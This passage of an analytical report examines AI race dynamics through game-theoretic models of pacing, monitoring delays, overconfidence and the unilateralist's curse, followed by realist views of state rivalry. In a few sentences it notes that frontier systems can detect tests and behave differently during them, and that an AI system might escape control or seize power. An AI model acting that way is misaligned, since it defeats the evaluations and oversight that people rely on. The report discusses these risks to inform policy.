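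| One firm whose rival never advanced | 1.9 | 44% |
| Two competing firms, at the upper bound | 3.5 | 78% |

Fudenberg and Koh prove that when firms see each other's decisions immediately, the technology always ends up between the values in the last two rows. With these numbers, the two firms reach the upper bound in at least one equilibrium. They do not go beyond it, because each firm knows that if it stops there, its rival will see this and want to stop too. Stopping together much earlier is not an equilibrium, because if one firm stopped after a year, the other would carry on alone for a while to gain market share.

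Firms in the model cannot reach the outcome in the first row because there is no penalty for breaking an agreement. If they could restart after stopping, as real firms can, the threat of resuming the race might support an early stop, but it might also prolong a race past the upper bound.

The result also changes if the hazard remains after everyone stops, because stopping then prevents only further increases in it. A severe but constant hazard therefore gives firms no reason to stop. Making the technology more dangerous at every level can prolong the race, because firms already facing a high risk have less future profit to protect.

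### Rivalry that looks like over-optimism

The upper bound is also the point at which a single firm would stop if it kept believing, wrongly, that its rival was about to stop. The firm expects every further step to put it ahead, but each time the rival advances too and the lead doesn't appear.

The two competing firms both know the hazard, and each correctly predicts what the other will do. Each continues because, if it stopped before the upper bound, its rival could carry on and take market share. Even so, they can stop at exactly the same point as the deluded firm.

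In this model, rivalry alone can explain why both firms are still developing at a hazard of 0.7 a year when their profits are growing by only 30 percent a year. An outsider therefore couldn't conclude from this behaviour alone that the firms' executives overrate the gains. To tell overconfidence from rivalry, the outsider would need to know what each firm's executives expected the rival to do, or what they would have done without one.

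The imaginary firm is over-optimistic about getting ahead of its rival, but it judges the risk of disaster correctly. Fudenberg and Koh have therefore not shown that rivalry looks the same as overconfidence in one's own safeguards.

### When news travels slowly

So far, each firm has learned immediately when its rival stops. If the news instead arrives after a random delay, a firm that stops first loses market share while its rival, unaware, keeps going. The firm that stopped also remains exposed to a disaster that its rival might cause.

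If the average delay is long enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, in which disaster is eventually certain, although there are also equilibria in which both firms stop. In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example, the hazard is 1 a year, which means a 63 percent chance of disaster within a year. The average delay would have to exceed 15 years for racing forever to be an equilibrium. Racing forever is worth only about 1.2 times a firm's current annual profit, while stopping safely together is worth 10 times, so even a small chance that the rival will respond in time makes it worth stopping first.

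Delays in learning what rivals have done therefore do not, by themselves, convincingly explain why firms would race forever with a technology that dangerous. Such delays matter more when the hazard is only slightly higher than the growth in profit, or when firms care less about the distant future.

Shorter delays cause a smaller problem. Each firm wants to stop second, because the second firm gains a little market share before it learns that the first has stopped. In the August version of the paper, Fudenberg and Koh describe this as a war of attrition, in which each side holds out in the hope that the other will give in first. Both firms lose by waiting, and the gain from stopping second shrinks as the delay gets shorter. With fast enough monitoring, the technology therefore goes past the upper bound by an amount at most roughly proportional to the average delay.

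### When a firm doubts its rival

Doubt about whether the rival is rational does more damage. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm might be a "crazy type" that never stops, whatever the danger. They call a firm's belief that its rival is rational "trust", and find three zones.

With low trust, no firm stops in any equilibrium. With medium trust, neither firm is willing to stop first. Rational firms stop together immediately in one equilibrium, and nobody stops in another. With high trust, stopping first becomes worthwhile, and two rational firms are unlikely to race forever.

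The trust required depends heavily on the other assumptions. The first column of numbers below uses the example above with an average delay of two years. In the second column, the hazard is 0.6 a year instead of 1, and firms discount future profits at 30 percent a year instead of 10.

| Zone | Chance that the rival is rational: hazard 1, patient firms | Hazard 0.6, less patient firms |
|---|---|---|
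| **Low:** always race | below 9% | below 64% |
| **Medium:** stop together or race | 9–17% | 64–90% |
| **High:** stopping first can pay | above 17% | above 90% |

In the first case, a firm would have to be over 90 percent sure that its rival was crazy before racing became inevitable. In the second, even a firm that thought its rival was probably rational might never stop. We do not know which case is closer to AI development, so we cannot use the model to judge whether the companies trust one another enough to stop.

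The zones depend on what firms believe about their rivals, whether or not those beliefs are true. Two rational firms that each wrongly think the other is reckless will race until a disaster happens. A company that sees itself as the only responsible developer could therefore help cause the race it fears, even if it judges the technology's dangers correctly.

Better monitoring can also make things worse at some levels of trust. Suppose the firms in the first case each think there is an 8 percent chance that the other is rational. When the average delay is more than about 2.3 years, stopping together is an equilibrium. When it is between about 7 months and 2.3 years, every equilibrium is a race. When it is shorter than that, stopping first becomes worthwhile.

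This happens because faster news has two effects. It shortens the time during which a firm that stops first is exposed, which encourages firms to stop first. But it also reduces what a firm loses by racing until it has proof that its rival has stopped, which undermines a plan to stop together on an agreed date. Partial improvements in monitoring can undermine such a plan before they shorten the exposure enough to help. This is a reason to aim for very fast monitoring, or to build trust at the same time, but not a case for secrecy in general.

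### Keeping pace with safety

In September 2026, Amodei called for pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability development so that safety work can keep up. This is a less extreme form of caution than a permanent stop. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines whether two firms that care only about profit could pace development without government intervention.

In the new model, each firm can set its speed anywhere from zero to full at any time. Safety research and institutions advance at a steady rate, and their progress determines how capable a system can be without danger. There is no risk while the leading firm is at or below this threshold. Once it goes above the threshold, the hazard lasts until safety catches up, even if both firms pause.

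The researchers focus on two patterns of behaviour. In the racing profile, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing profile, when the firms are level, they race up to the threshold and then advance only as fast as safety does. If they are moderately above the threshold, they pause. A firm that is behind goes at full speed to catch up, while the leader decides whether to wait for it.

#### A worked case

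Suppose the firms are level and exactly on the threshold, and the hazard is constant above it. If both go at full speed, their profits grow by 0.2 a year (20 percent). Safety moves at half that speed, so if both firms keep pace with it, their profits grow by 0.1 a year with no risk.

Racing therefore adds 0.1 a year to profit growth and also adds the hazard. Joint pacing is better than joint racing when

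hazard > 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 a year.

In general, the cutoff is (1 − g)(α − β), where g is the speed of safety, α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers that profit. Here g is 0.5 and α − β is 0.2.

This calculation compares only outcomes in which both firms do the same thing, so it does not rule out defection by a firm that hopes to race while its rival keeps pacing. To see what a defector could gain, suppose α is 0.5, β is 0.3, the hazard is 0.15 a year, and firms discount future profits at 30 percent a year. The outcomes are then worth the following multiples of a firm's current annual profit.

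| What happens | Value to the firm |
|---|---|
| Both firms pace | 5 |
| Both firms race | 4 |
| The firm races and its rival never responds | 10 |

A firm that defected by racing would double its value if its rival never responded, but its value would fall from 5 to 4 if the rival immediately raced too. Pacing therefore depends on the rival noticing and reacting. One arrangement that works is for both firms to pace until either defects, and then to race forever.

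#### Three regions of risk

With these numbers, when the hazard is below 0.1 a year, racing is an equilibrium but permanent pacing is not, because either firm would do better by racing. Between 0.1 and 0.25, both are equilibria. Above 0.25, pacing is still an equilibrium but unconditional racing is not.

The upper cutoff, (1 − g)α, is derived from the case of a leader on the threshold whose rival will race whatever happens. If the leader slows to half speed, it avoids the hazard until its rival catches up but gives up 0.25 a year of profit growth, so slowing is worthwhile only if the hazard is above 0.25.

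In the middle region, two firms that both prefer pacing can still end up racing. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader facing a rival determined to race would get a payoff of 0.3396 by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing at once. The leader therefore races, even though the difference is only about 1.5 percent. Slowing down would give it a brief period of safety, but it would lose its lead and the race would then continue. If the leader expected its rival to pace after catching up, the same slowdown could lead to lasting safety.

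Faster progress on safety, a higher hazard and more patient firms all make pacing easier to sustain. Even under the pacing profile, however, the leader continues to race if capabilities are already so far ahead of safety that waiting for safety to catch up is not worthwhile. Firms that could have cooperated earlier may therefore fail to coordinate if they try late.

In a related model by Stafford and Trager (2022), the laggard gives up one kind of technology in return for a share of the leader's other discoveries. If the leader breaks its promise, the laggard can resume the race. When the rewards for winning are high, such an agreement works only if the gap between the two competitors is neither too large nor too small.

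#### Hidden progress inside companies

Companies use and test new models internally before releasing them, so a rival may not discover for months that a company has broken an agreement. Fudenberg and Koh include this delay by making each firm's internal progress visible only at deployment. A longer delay lets a defector build a larger lead, and the rival responds too late to take that lead away.

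In the worked case, with all the other numbers kept the same, the formula gives the longest delay at which neither firm wants to break an agreement to pace.

| Hazard per year | Longest delay that still allows pacing |
|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | None |
| 0.11 | 4 months |
| 0.15 | 22 months |
| 0.20 | 4.6 years |
| 0.25 or more | Any |

When the hazard is barely high enough to make pacing worthwhile, an agreement can survive at most four months of secrecy. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies could help by revealing progress before deployment. Faster news does no harm in this model, unlike in *Racing to Ruin*, because neither firm fears that the other is irrational.

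The model probably understates the problem with hidden systems because it assumes that a system creates no profit or danger until the company deploys it. In practice, a company can use an unreleased system to speed up its own research, and that system might escape control or help whoever steals it.

The firms in the model also agree about the hazard, which is an even larger simplification. If the hazard is 0.15 but one firm believes it is 0.05, that firm values joint racing at 6.7 instead of 4. It then prefers racing to pacing, so even perfect monitoring and certain retaliation would not keep it in the agreement.

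### How much restraint could an agreement buy?

Fudenberg and Koh explain when restraint can last, but they do not try to estimate its benefits for the AI industry. Gan quantifies a similar problem in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, but the three laboratories in his model fix their research shares at the start, so they cannot punish a rival that speeds up later.

Gan measures the incentive to race by how much safety a laboratory would have to gain to accept one more month of delay. He measures safety by total hazard, the sum of the monthly hazard rates over the period. Under a common rule for all three laboratories, a month's delay is worthwhile if it lowers total hazard by more than 0.0025. A racing laboratory accepts the delay only if it lowers total hazard by 0.0825, 33 times as much.

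That higher demand has three parts. The laboratory's preference for earlier rewards contributes 0.0025, as it does under the common rule. Each laboratory also counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, which contributes 0.005. The contest for the commercial prize contributes the remaining 0.075. It looks dominant partly because Gan set its strength to produce the racing speed he had assumed. In the model, a laboratory one year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with 33 percent when all three are level.

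In the model, racing can also undo some of the benefit of safety work. When the laboratories use their normal 5 percent of computing power for safety, the chance of catastrophe is 75.0 percent. If a rule forces each of them to use 25 percent, the chance falls to 53.6 percent. The drop is limited partly because the laboratories respond by raising the share they use for capability research from 50 percent to 75 percent, taking the extra computing power from customers.

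| Share spent on safety | Chance of catastrophe when racing | Chance under a common rule on research |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Setting a safety minimum therefore does much less in this scenario than limiting capability research. Gan applies the result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that adds safety audits but leaves companies free to choose their speed.

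The 75.0 percent is an input, and Gan's equations produce the 53.6 and 4.1 percent from it and from assumptions about how productive safety research is, how fast computing power grows and how much danger comes from each stage of progress. None of these percentages is an estimate of the risk from AI. If the input is 25 percent instead, the common rule with normal safety spending gives 3.8 percent, and the gap between racing and coordination shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. The direction of the result is more informative than its size, and even the direction depends on slower development giving safety research time to reduce the danger.

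If only one laboratory in this scenario cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the others reduce theirs from 50 percent to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. This drop is about a quarter of the one produced by a rule that binds all three.

Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to go slowly would not hold, because each laboratory would gain by speeding up again. This follows partly from his assumption that the laboratories choose their shares only once. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a voluntary arrangement can hold because each laboratory expects the others to speed up if it does, provided the hazard is high enough and the others find out soon enough.

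The time available to detect cheating may shrink during an agreement. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considers two countries that pause frontier development while their computing power continues to grow. With each month of growth, a country that cheats could reach the frozen frontier faster, leaving the other less time to detect it and respond. Monitoring therefore has to improve just to provide the same protection, and cooperation lasts only while the agreement's benefits to each country at least match its burdens. In one example, the countries can sustain the pause through month 18.9.

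## How overconfidence can lower caution

Most competitors in the models so far judge the danger and their rivals correctly. Real developers have to guess at both, and whether a wrong guess makes them less careful depends on what they are wrong about. Four beliefs matter most: that a developer's own safeguards work, that it is ahead, that it is more responsible than its rivals, and that its rivals are close behind or reckless.

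### Four beliefs a developer may hold too strongly

Overconfidence lowers caution most directly when a developer trusts its safeguards too much. The developer in the earlier example believes its filters stop 99 in 100 attempts to extract advice on weapons, but they stop only 90. If it will tolerate ten successful attempts a month, it is willing to release its model to a public that makes 1,000 attempts a month, and 100 of them succeed. The company believes it has kept to its limit, so its staff may not notice that the risk is ten times what they accepted.

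*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests how such trust might build up. Frontier systems can often detect tests and sometimes behave differently during them, so a good test result may overstate how safe a system is in use. Apparent success in controlling AGI could also make companies and governments complacent. The paper compares this to nuclear weapons, where decades without a nuclear war have led states to act as if deterrence will never fail.

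Underestimating the risk of catastrophe does not always change a state's decision. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) presents a model in which pausing becomes a state's best response once the risk passes a threshold, which depends on the capability gap between the state and its rival. If the threshold were 20 percent, a state that estimated the risk at 15 percent when it was really 25 percent would race when it should pause. A state that estimated the risk at 30 percent when it was really 60 percent would make a larger error but still pause.

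A developer that overrates its lead has a reason to be more careful, because it thinks it can take more care and still win. *Less Risk, More Effort* (Jacober and Santos-Pinto, 2025) finds a related effect in a model of tournaments. Two equally able contestants each choose between two methods with the same average result, one reliable and one erratic, and then decide how hard to work. If they judge their abilities correctly, both choose the erratic method, because luck then matters more and they can work less. If each wrongly believes he is much better than the other, both choose the reliable method, because bad luck could make them lose a contest they expect to win. A small bias does not produce this switch.

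In that model, risk means variable performance, not danger to other people. The result therefore applies to AI safety only where the gamble that might win the race is also the unsafe choice. Lagging players faced that situation in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, where unsafe development was a way for them to catch up.

The belief that one is more responsible than one's rivals adds a reason to hurry. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calls this the "Saviour's Trap" and puts the gain from deploying AGI before a rival at

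π₁V − I + D(π₁ − π₂),

where V is the value of the prize, I is the cost of deploying, D is the loss in a catastrophe, and π₁ and π₂ are the chances that the developer's own system and the rival's system are safe. Suppose I is 30 and both chances are 60 percent. The last term is then zero, and deploying first pays once the prize is worth more than 50. Now suppose the developer believes its own chance is 70 percent, and a catastrophe would cost it 200. Deploying first seems to save it a further 0.1 × 200 = 20, so the prize needs to be worth only about 14. If a catastrophe would cost 400, deploying first looks worthwhile even for a worthless prize. Among developers that trust themselves more than their rivals, those that fear catastrophe most are therefore in the greatest hurry.

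The extra 20 is a benefit if the developer is in fact safer and the rival would otherwise deploy. The trap arises when the belief is false, or when two developers both hold it and each cuts its safety research short to beat the other. According to the paper, Amodei, Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI all justify their part in the race by claiming to be better at safety than their rivals. This interpretation is poorly supported in Altman's case, because the argument the paper attributes to him compares an American-led AGI with authoritarian alternatives, not OpenAI with other American companies. If the heads of three companies each thought theirs was the safest, at least two would be wrong, but we could not tell which from their statements alone.

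A developer may also be too sure that its rivals are close or reckless. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in July 2025 that some competitors may not care about the risks. He said they would celebrate if Anthropic slowed down, because they would have a better chance of winning and of recruiting ambitious staff. If he is right, a company that slows down alone gives up influence for little gain in safety. But a developer that wrongly assumes this about its rivals may decide against slowing down when they might have done the same.

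The same uncertainty affects governments. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* finds little sign in China of the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and warns that American talk of a race could start one. It suggests that some people who spread this story probably believe it, while others may be exaggerating the threat on purpose, so only the first group could be overconfident.

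A developer can hardly be certain both that it is far ahead and that its rivals are close, and these two beliefs have opposite effects on caution. We can therefore predict very little about a developer's caution from its overconfidence unless we know which belief it is overconfident about.

### The Armstrong model with mistaken competitors

Below, this report extends the model by Armstrong and colleagues so that teams can be wrong. The extension is not a published result.

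Take the earlier case of a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, where the leader can choose a safety of at most 0.4 (the lead divided by the enmity). Suppose the follower overrates its own safety by half, so that when its true chance of avoiding a disaster is 20 percent, it believes the chance is 30 percent. If the leader's safety is s, the follower can win with a safety of just under s − 0.2, which it thinks is worth 1.5(s − 0.2). Letting the leader win is worth 0.5s to it. The follower has no reason to cut corners as long as

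0.5s ≥ 1.5(s − 0.2),

which simplifies to s ≤ 0.3. The leader judges everything correctly, including its rival's mistake, but it must lower its safety from 0.4 to 0.3 to stay ahead. The chance of disaster rises from 60 to 70 percent. If the leader did not know about the mistake, it would stay at 0.4, and the follower would win with a safety of just under 0.2.

The table shows the results of other mistakes when the true lead and enmity stay the same. The team that is not mistaken correctly predicts what the other team will do.

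| Mistake | Leader's safety | Winner | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | Leader | 60% |
| Follower overrates its own safety by half | 0.3 | Leader | 70% |
| Follower thinks the leader is half as safe as it is | 0.27 | Leader | 73% |
| Leader thinks its lead is 0.25 | 0.5 | Follower | 70% |
| Leader thinks its lead is 0.4 | 0.8 | Follower | 40% |
| Leader thinks its lead is 0.1 | 0.2 | Leader | 80% |
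| Leader thinks the follower's enmity is 1 | 0.2 | Leader | 80% |

A leader that overestimates its lead chooses more safety and loses the race. Whether this makes a disaster more likely depends on the size of the error. If the leader thinks its lead is 0.25, it chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the follower wins with just under 0.3, which is less safe than the 0.4 a better-informed leader would have chosen. If the leader thinks its lead is 0.4, the follower can win with a safety level of just under 0.6, which is safer than if nobody had been mistaken.

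In the last two rows, the leader overestimates how close or hostile its rival is and gives up half its safety for no benefit. It then wins the race, so the result gives it no reason to suspect that it was wrong.

In this model, a leader's overconfidence in its own safeguards raises the risk of disaster when competition is weak enough to let it choose how safe to be. If its rival already limits it to a safety of 0.4, overconfidence changes nothing, because the leader still wants more safety than it can have. With a lead of 0.5, the leader could choose complete safety. But if it overrates its safety by half, it believes it has reached that level at 0.67. If further precautions have any drawback, it stops there and runs a 33 percent risk of a disaster it could have avoided.

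### The unilateralist's curse

Even if developers are not overconfident on average, the most confident one may decide for all of them. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe this problem for any project that each of several people could carry out alone. In their model, everyone wants only what is good for the world, and each person goes ahead if their own estimate of the project's value is positive. Random error makes each estimate as likely to be too low as too high.

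Suppose the true value of releasing an AI system is −1, meaning the release would do harm, and developers' errors in estimating it follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A developer goes ahead only if its error is greater than +1, which happens 16 percent of the time. If five developers judge independently, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.84 to the fifth power, or 42 percent, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 58 percent. With ten developers, that chance rises to 82 percent.

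None of these developers is biased. If each also overestimated the project's value by 0.5, a single developer would go ahead 31 percent of the time, and at least one of five would do so 84 percent of the time. Shared errors lower the chance that anyone goes ahead. Without that bias, five developers who relied on the same evidence and made exactly the same error would all go ahead together only 16 percent of the time. AI companies read much of the same research and hire one another's staff, so their errors probably overlap, which would make the 58 percent figure too high.

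Bostrom and colleagues illustrate the problem with Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859 and expected them to do little harm. Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

#### The winner's curse

A similar problem arises in auctions. When bidders estimate the value of the same object, such as a licence to drill for oil, the highest bid tends to come from whoever has overestimated it most. The winner therefore often pays too much, even if the bidders' average estimate is correct. With five bidders and the same errors as above, the highest estimate is on average 1.16 above the true value. The main difference is that an overoptimistic bidder bears the loss from its own mistake, while a developer that wrongly releases a dangerous system imposes much of the harm on others.

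A company that spends the most to finish first in an AI race may have overrated the prize. Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast is not clearly good for developers, even from a selfish point of view.

Sensible bidders protect themselves by bidding less than their own estimate of an item's value. Developers could likewise require a higher estimate of a project's value before they go ahead. For projects that are as likely to be good as bad, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of two developers should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if its estimate is above about 1. Under this rule, the chance that at least one of four developers carries out the harmful project in the example drops from 50 to 9 percent. A good project with a true value of +1 would still go ahead 94 percent of the time.

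The online essay *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* points out that fully rational developers would not simply follow their own judgement. A developer's choice matters only if all the others hold back, and their restraint may be evidence against going ahead. Suppose a project is equally likely to be good or harmful, and each of five developers forms an impression that is right 75 percent of the time. If only one of them has a favourable impression, the chance that the project is good is about 4 percent.

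But if every developer held back for this reason, their restraint would no longer reveal what they thought. The essay's solution is for developers with a favourable impression to go ahead only some of the time. Its formulas give the following results for five developers and a harmful project.

| How developers decide | Chance that the harmful project goes ahead |
|---|---|
| Each follows its own impression | 76% |
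| Each allows for what the others' restraint reveals | 43% |
| All accept a majority vote | 10% |

Developers gain much more by pooling their judgements than by each reasoning perfectly alone. The essay cites research in which companies bidding in US federal auctions allowed for the winner's curse impressively well, so real firms can reason this way. But those bidders would have lost their own money if they had got it wrong.

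#### Is the project harmful in the first place?

The curse is mainly a concern when the project is actually harmful. If the project's true value is +1, a single developer wrongly abandons it 16 percent of the time, but at least one of five almost always goes ahead. Having several independent developers then guards against excessive caution. The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues that this has usually been the case, citing examples such as Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who promoted handwashing against the opinion of his profession. Its writer fears that a general rule of deferring to the majority would slow progress everywhere.

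Bostrom and colleagues concede that such a rule might not have made history go better. But they add that people may remember lone dissenters' successes better than their failures, and that past societies may have been so conformist that the curse partly offset their conformity.

Anyone who invokes the unilateralist's curse against a particular AI release still has to show that the release would be harmful, which is usually what the two sides disagree about. But the calculation of the best threshold for acting doesn't assume harm. Even when a project is as likely to be good as bad, the calculation shows that four developers should each be more careful than a lone developer.

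Institutions can also remove much of the problem. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that may have side effects. The researcher should pass it on, because later testing exists to catch such dangers. Armstrong expects the curse to matter most for rare but extreme risks, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. He wrote that future AI would combine all three, but that the AI of 2016 did not.

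The same calculation applies to a joint pause, which any one developer can prevent by refusing to join. If a pause has a true value of +1 and each of five developers joins only if its own estimate is positive, at least one refuses 58 percent of the time. The same random errors can therefore prevent a useful agreement as well as cause a harmful release.

A reader of the second essay notes in a comment that its argument assumes everyone is pursuing the same common good. Competing companies also want the rewards for themselves, which gives each an extra reason to go ahead.

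### When overconfidence pays

*The Evolution of Overconfidence* (Johnson and Fowler, 2009) shows that competition can favor overconfident individuals, even if overconfidence leads to bad decisions. In its model, two individuals want a resource worth r. If only one claims it, that individual gets it without a fight. If both claim it, they fight, each loses c, and the stronger one wins the resource. Neither can judge the other's strength exactly, and each claims the resource if it believes it is the stronger. Successful types become more common, either because they have more offspring or because others copy them.

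When r is more than 1.5 times c, only individuals that overestimate their own strength remain. In simulations with errors of varying size, the threshold is about 0.7 times c. It drops to 0.45 times c if fighting harms the winner only a fifth as much as it harms the loser.

Overconfidence can be an advantage because a cautious individual misses opportunities. If the prize is worth 3 and each rival loses 1 by fighting, two evenly matched rivals that both claim the prize can each expect 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5, which is better than walking away with nothing. Sometimes a stronger rival makes no claim, and the bolder individual gets the prize without a fight. But if the prize is worth only 0.5, a fight has an expected value of −0.75, and individuals that underrate themselves do better.

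Johnson and Fowler also find that overconfidence grows as rivals become harder to assess. They expect it to be especially common with complex new technologies, and suggest that it can spread among firms by imitation. Frontier AI seems to fit, since the prizes are enormous and nobody knows exactly what competitors can do. But the model is about overrating one's strength against a rival. It gives no reason to think that evolution or competition favours overrating one's safeguards, and nobody has measured r/c, the ratio of the prize's value to the cost of conflict, for an AI company.

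A more serious limit is that this model assigns losses only to those who fight. Suppose instead that each of ten firms can make a bold move that earns it 3 but adds danger that lowers every firm's payoff by 1, including its own. If one firm makes the move, it gains 2 and the other nine lose 1 each. Firms that copy the most successful competitor will copy the bold one. Once all ten are bold, each earns 3 and loses 10. Overconfidence still gives each firm an advantage over its rivals, although it makes all of them worse off.

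Johnson and Fowler acknowledge that a bias that helped people in the past may do harm today, where conflict has become more damaging relative to its rewards. Trial and error can correct such a bias only if some competitors survive their mistakes and others learn from them, so it would not work after a catastrophe that left no one to learn.

### Who founds, funds and stays

Developers could be optimistic as a group even if the population they came from had no bias. Suppose a hundred teams each estimate the value of building frontier AI, with a true value of −1 and the same errors as before. Their estimates are correct on average, but about 16 are positive. Those 16 teams, whose estimates average about +0.5, go ahead. The other 84 never build the capacity to develop such systems. Everyone in a survey of active developers would then approve of a harmful project, although none generally tended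 to overestimate.

Bostrom and colleagues raise a similar concern about letting only developers capable of carrying out a project vote on whether it should go ahead. People who had already judged the project a bad idea might have no vote because they never acquired the means to carry it out.

Real overconfidence would strengthen this filter. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, 2025) models contests in which players overestimate how much their effort affects the outcome, and finds that more overconfidence always brings in more competitors. It also makes them compete harder when the bias is small relative to the number of players, but less hard when the bias is large. An overconfident field could therefore have many competitors without intense effort from each, though in most of the race models, having more competitors is enough to make them less careful.

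Funding may also select for optimism. When several investors value the same start-up, the one willing to pay most is likely to be among the most optimistic about it, as in the winner's curse. A founder who sounds certain may find it easier to raise money than one who lists everything that could go wrong.

Overconfident people may then rise within a company and stay there longer. Jacober and Santos-Pinto cite a model by Goel and Thakor in which managers who underestimate the risk of their projects are more likely to become chief executives. They also cite a study by Hoffman and Burks in which truck drivers' overestimates of their own productivity reduced turnover, which benefited employers. Competition between firms can also favor overconfidence. In a model by Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2024), a moderately confident player works harder than a rival and can beat a more able one, while a very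 confident player works less hard. None of this research was on AI companies, so it shows only that selection for overconfidence is plausible there.

Some evidence suggests that people have left because they were worried. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* cites the safety researchers who resigned from OpenAI in 2024, including Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led its Superalignment team. It reports that departing researchers were concerned that commercial deadlines were taking precedence over safety. Such departures leave a company with fewer people inclined to object. However, they do not show that those who stayed overestimated its safeguards, because the two groups might have agreed about the danger but disagreed about how much of it to accept.

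Selection also favours some people who think AI is very dangerous, because those who trust one company more than the others have a strong reason to work there. Wiblin describes Karnofsky as believing that humanity is handling the arrival of AGI about as badly as possible, yet Karnofsky joined Anthropic. A company that attracts people for this reason may judge the dangers of AI accurately and still be too sure that it will handle them better than its rivals would.

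## Realism and its critics on rivalry between states

Governments, like companies, may trust themselves more than their rivals, but they find it harder to hold one another to shared rules. A national government can make every AI company on its territory follow the same safety rule, but no authority can impose one on both the United States and China. Realism is the family of theories holding that states must look to their own power and security because there is no authority above them. Realists have the best-known explanation of why a state would keep building a technology it knows is dangerous.

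### Why a state might refuse to slow down alone

Realists call the absence of a world government "anarchy". A state that is attacked, or whose treaty partner cheats, has no higher authority to turn to. It also cannot be sure what other states intend, and a friendly government may lose power to a hostile one. So it has to plan for what other states could do to it, whatever they promise.

What other states could do to a country depends on their relative power. Doubling an army does not make a country safer if its neighbour has tripled its own. Kenneth Waltz, whose 1979 book gave realism its modern form, argued that insecure states therefore ask who would gain more from a joint project, and may turn down a deal that would benefit both sides.

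A country that slows its AI development alone loses relative power, and its rival can partly cancel the reduction in risk by carrying on. Even a joint slowdown may fail, because the leader fears it would help the follower catch up or the follower fears it would make the lead permanent. All of this can happen even if both governments judge the danger correctly. Realists therefore give a reason to expect what the race models call high enmity between states.

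### How much power is enough?

Realists disagree about how much power a state should want. John Mearsheimer, the leading offensive realist, argued in 2001 that states can never know how much power will keep them safe, so they seek as much as they can get. He thought no state could dominate the world without clear nuclear superiority over all the others, mainly because armies cannot easily cross oceans.

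Some people expect advanced AI to remove that limit. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough for its holder to take control of the world. If AI could provide such a lead, an offensive realist would expect every great power to race for it and to consider attacking a rival that was about to gain it first.

Defensive realists, including Waltz and Robert Jervis, think states mainly want to keep what they have. A state that seeks dominance frightens others into arming or forming alliances against it, and may end up less safe. On this view, the United States needs enough AI capability to prevent China from dominating it, but trying to dominate China would provoke more Chinese spending, theft and sabotage. Defensive realists can therefore recommend restraint without assuming that the rival is friendly.

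Both schools usually assume that states control the power they build. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that a superintelligent system that escaped control could gain power over every state, including the one that built it. A government that cares most about its own survival therefore has reason to fear even a race it expects to win.

### The security dilemma

States can alarm one another without wanting to. Suppose the United States builds a huge data centre to find and repair weaknesses in its own software. The same computers could find weaknesses in Chinese software, so China builds a larger one, and American officials conclude that they were right to worry. This is the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and provoke a response.

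In a 1978 article, Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether states can tell offensive weapons and policies from defensive ones.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offence and defence look alike** | Severe: protecting oneself threatens others, and waiting is risky | Milder: arms cause alarm, but both sides can be secure |
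| **States can tell them apart** | Peaceful states can signal their intentions, but aggression may pay | Mildest: states can defend themselves without threatening anyone |

AI seems to belong in the top row. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are deeply integrated and often do the same things. Inspectors would need access to both military and commercial secrets to check an arms control treaty. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a "cartel" to enforce standards, such as separate hardware or watermarks, that would make military AI recognisable. That would move AI to Jervis's bottom row.

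Experts disagree about how much AI will help attackers. Some fear that it will help them design biological weapons, or find the submarines and mobile missile launchers that a country could use to retaliate after a nuclear attack. James Fearon doubts that AI could make a disarming first strike reliable. A defender can use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep systems off computer networks, and the attacker cannot rehearse against the real target. If he is right, even a country with much better AI could not safely invade a rival that has nuclear weapons, so falling behind in AI would be less dangerous than offensive realists fear.

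Karl Mueller, another contributor, adds that leaders act on what they believe AI can do. A false belief that a rival will soon be able to disarm their country could be enough to prompt an attack.

The dilemma is weakest for work that helps a rival keep control of its own systems. No country benefits when another loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* recommends sharing AI safety research in the same spirit. The comparison is imperfect because a method that makes AI follow instructions more reliably may also make it a better weapon.

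### Where overconfidence comes in

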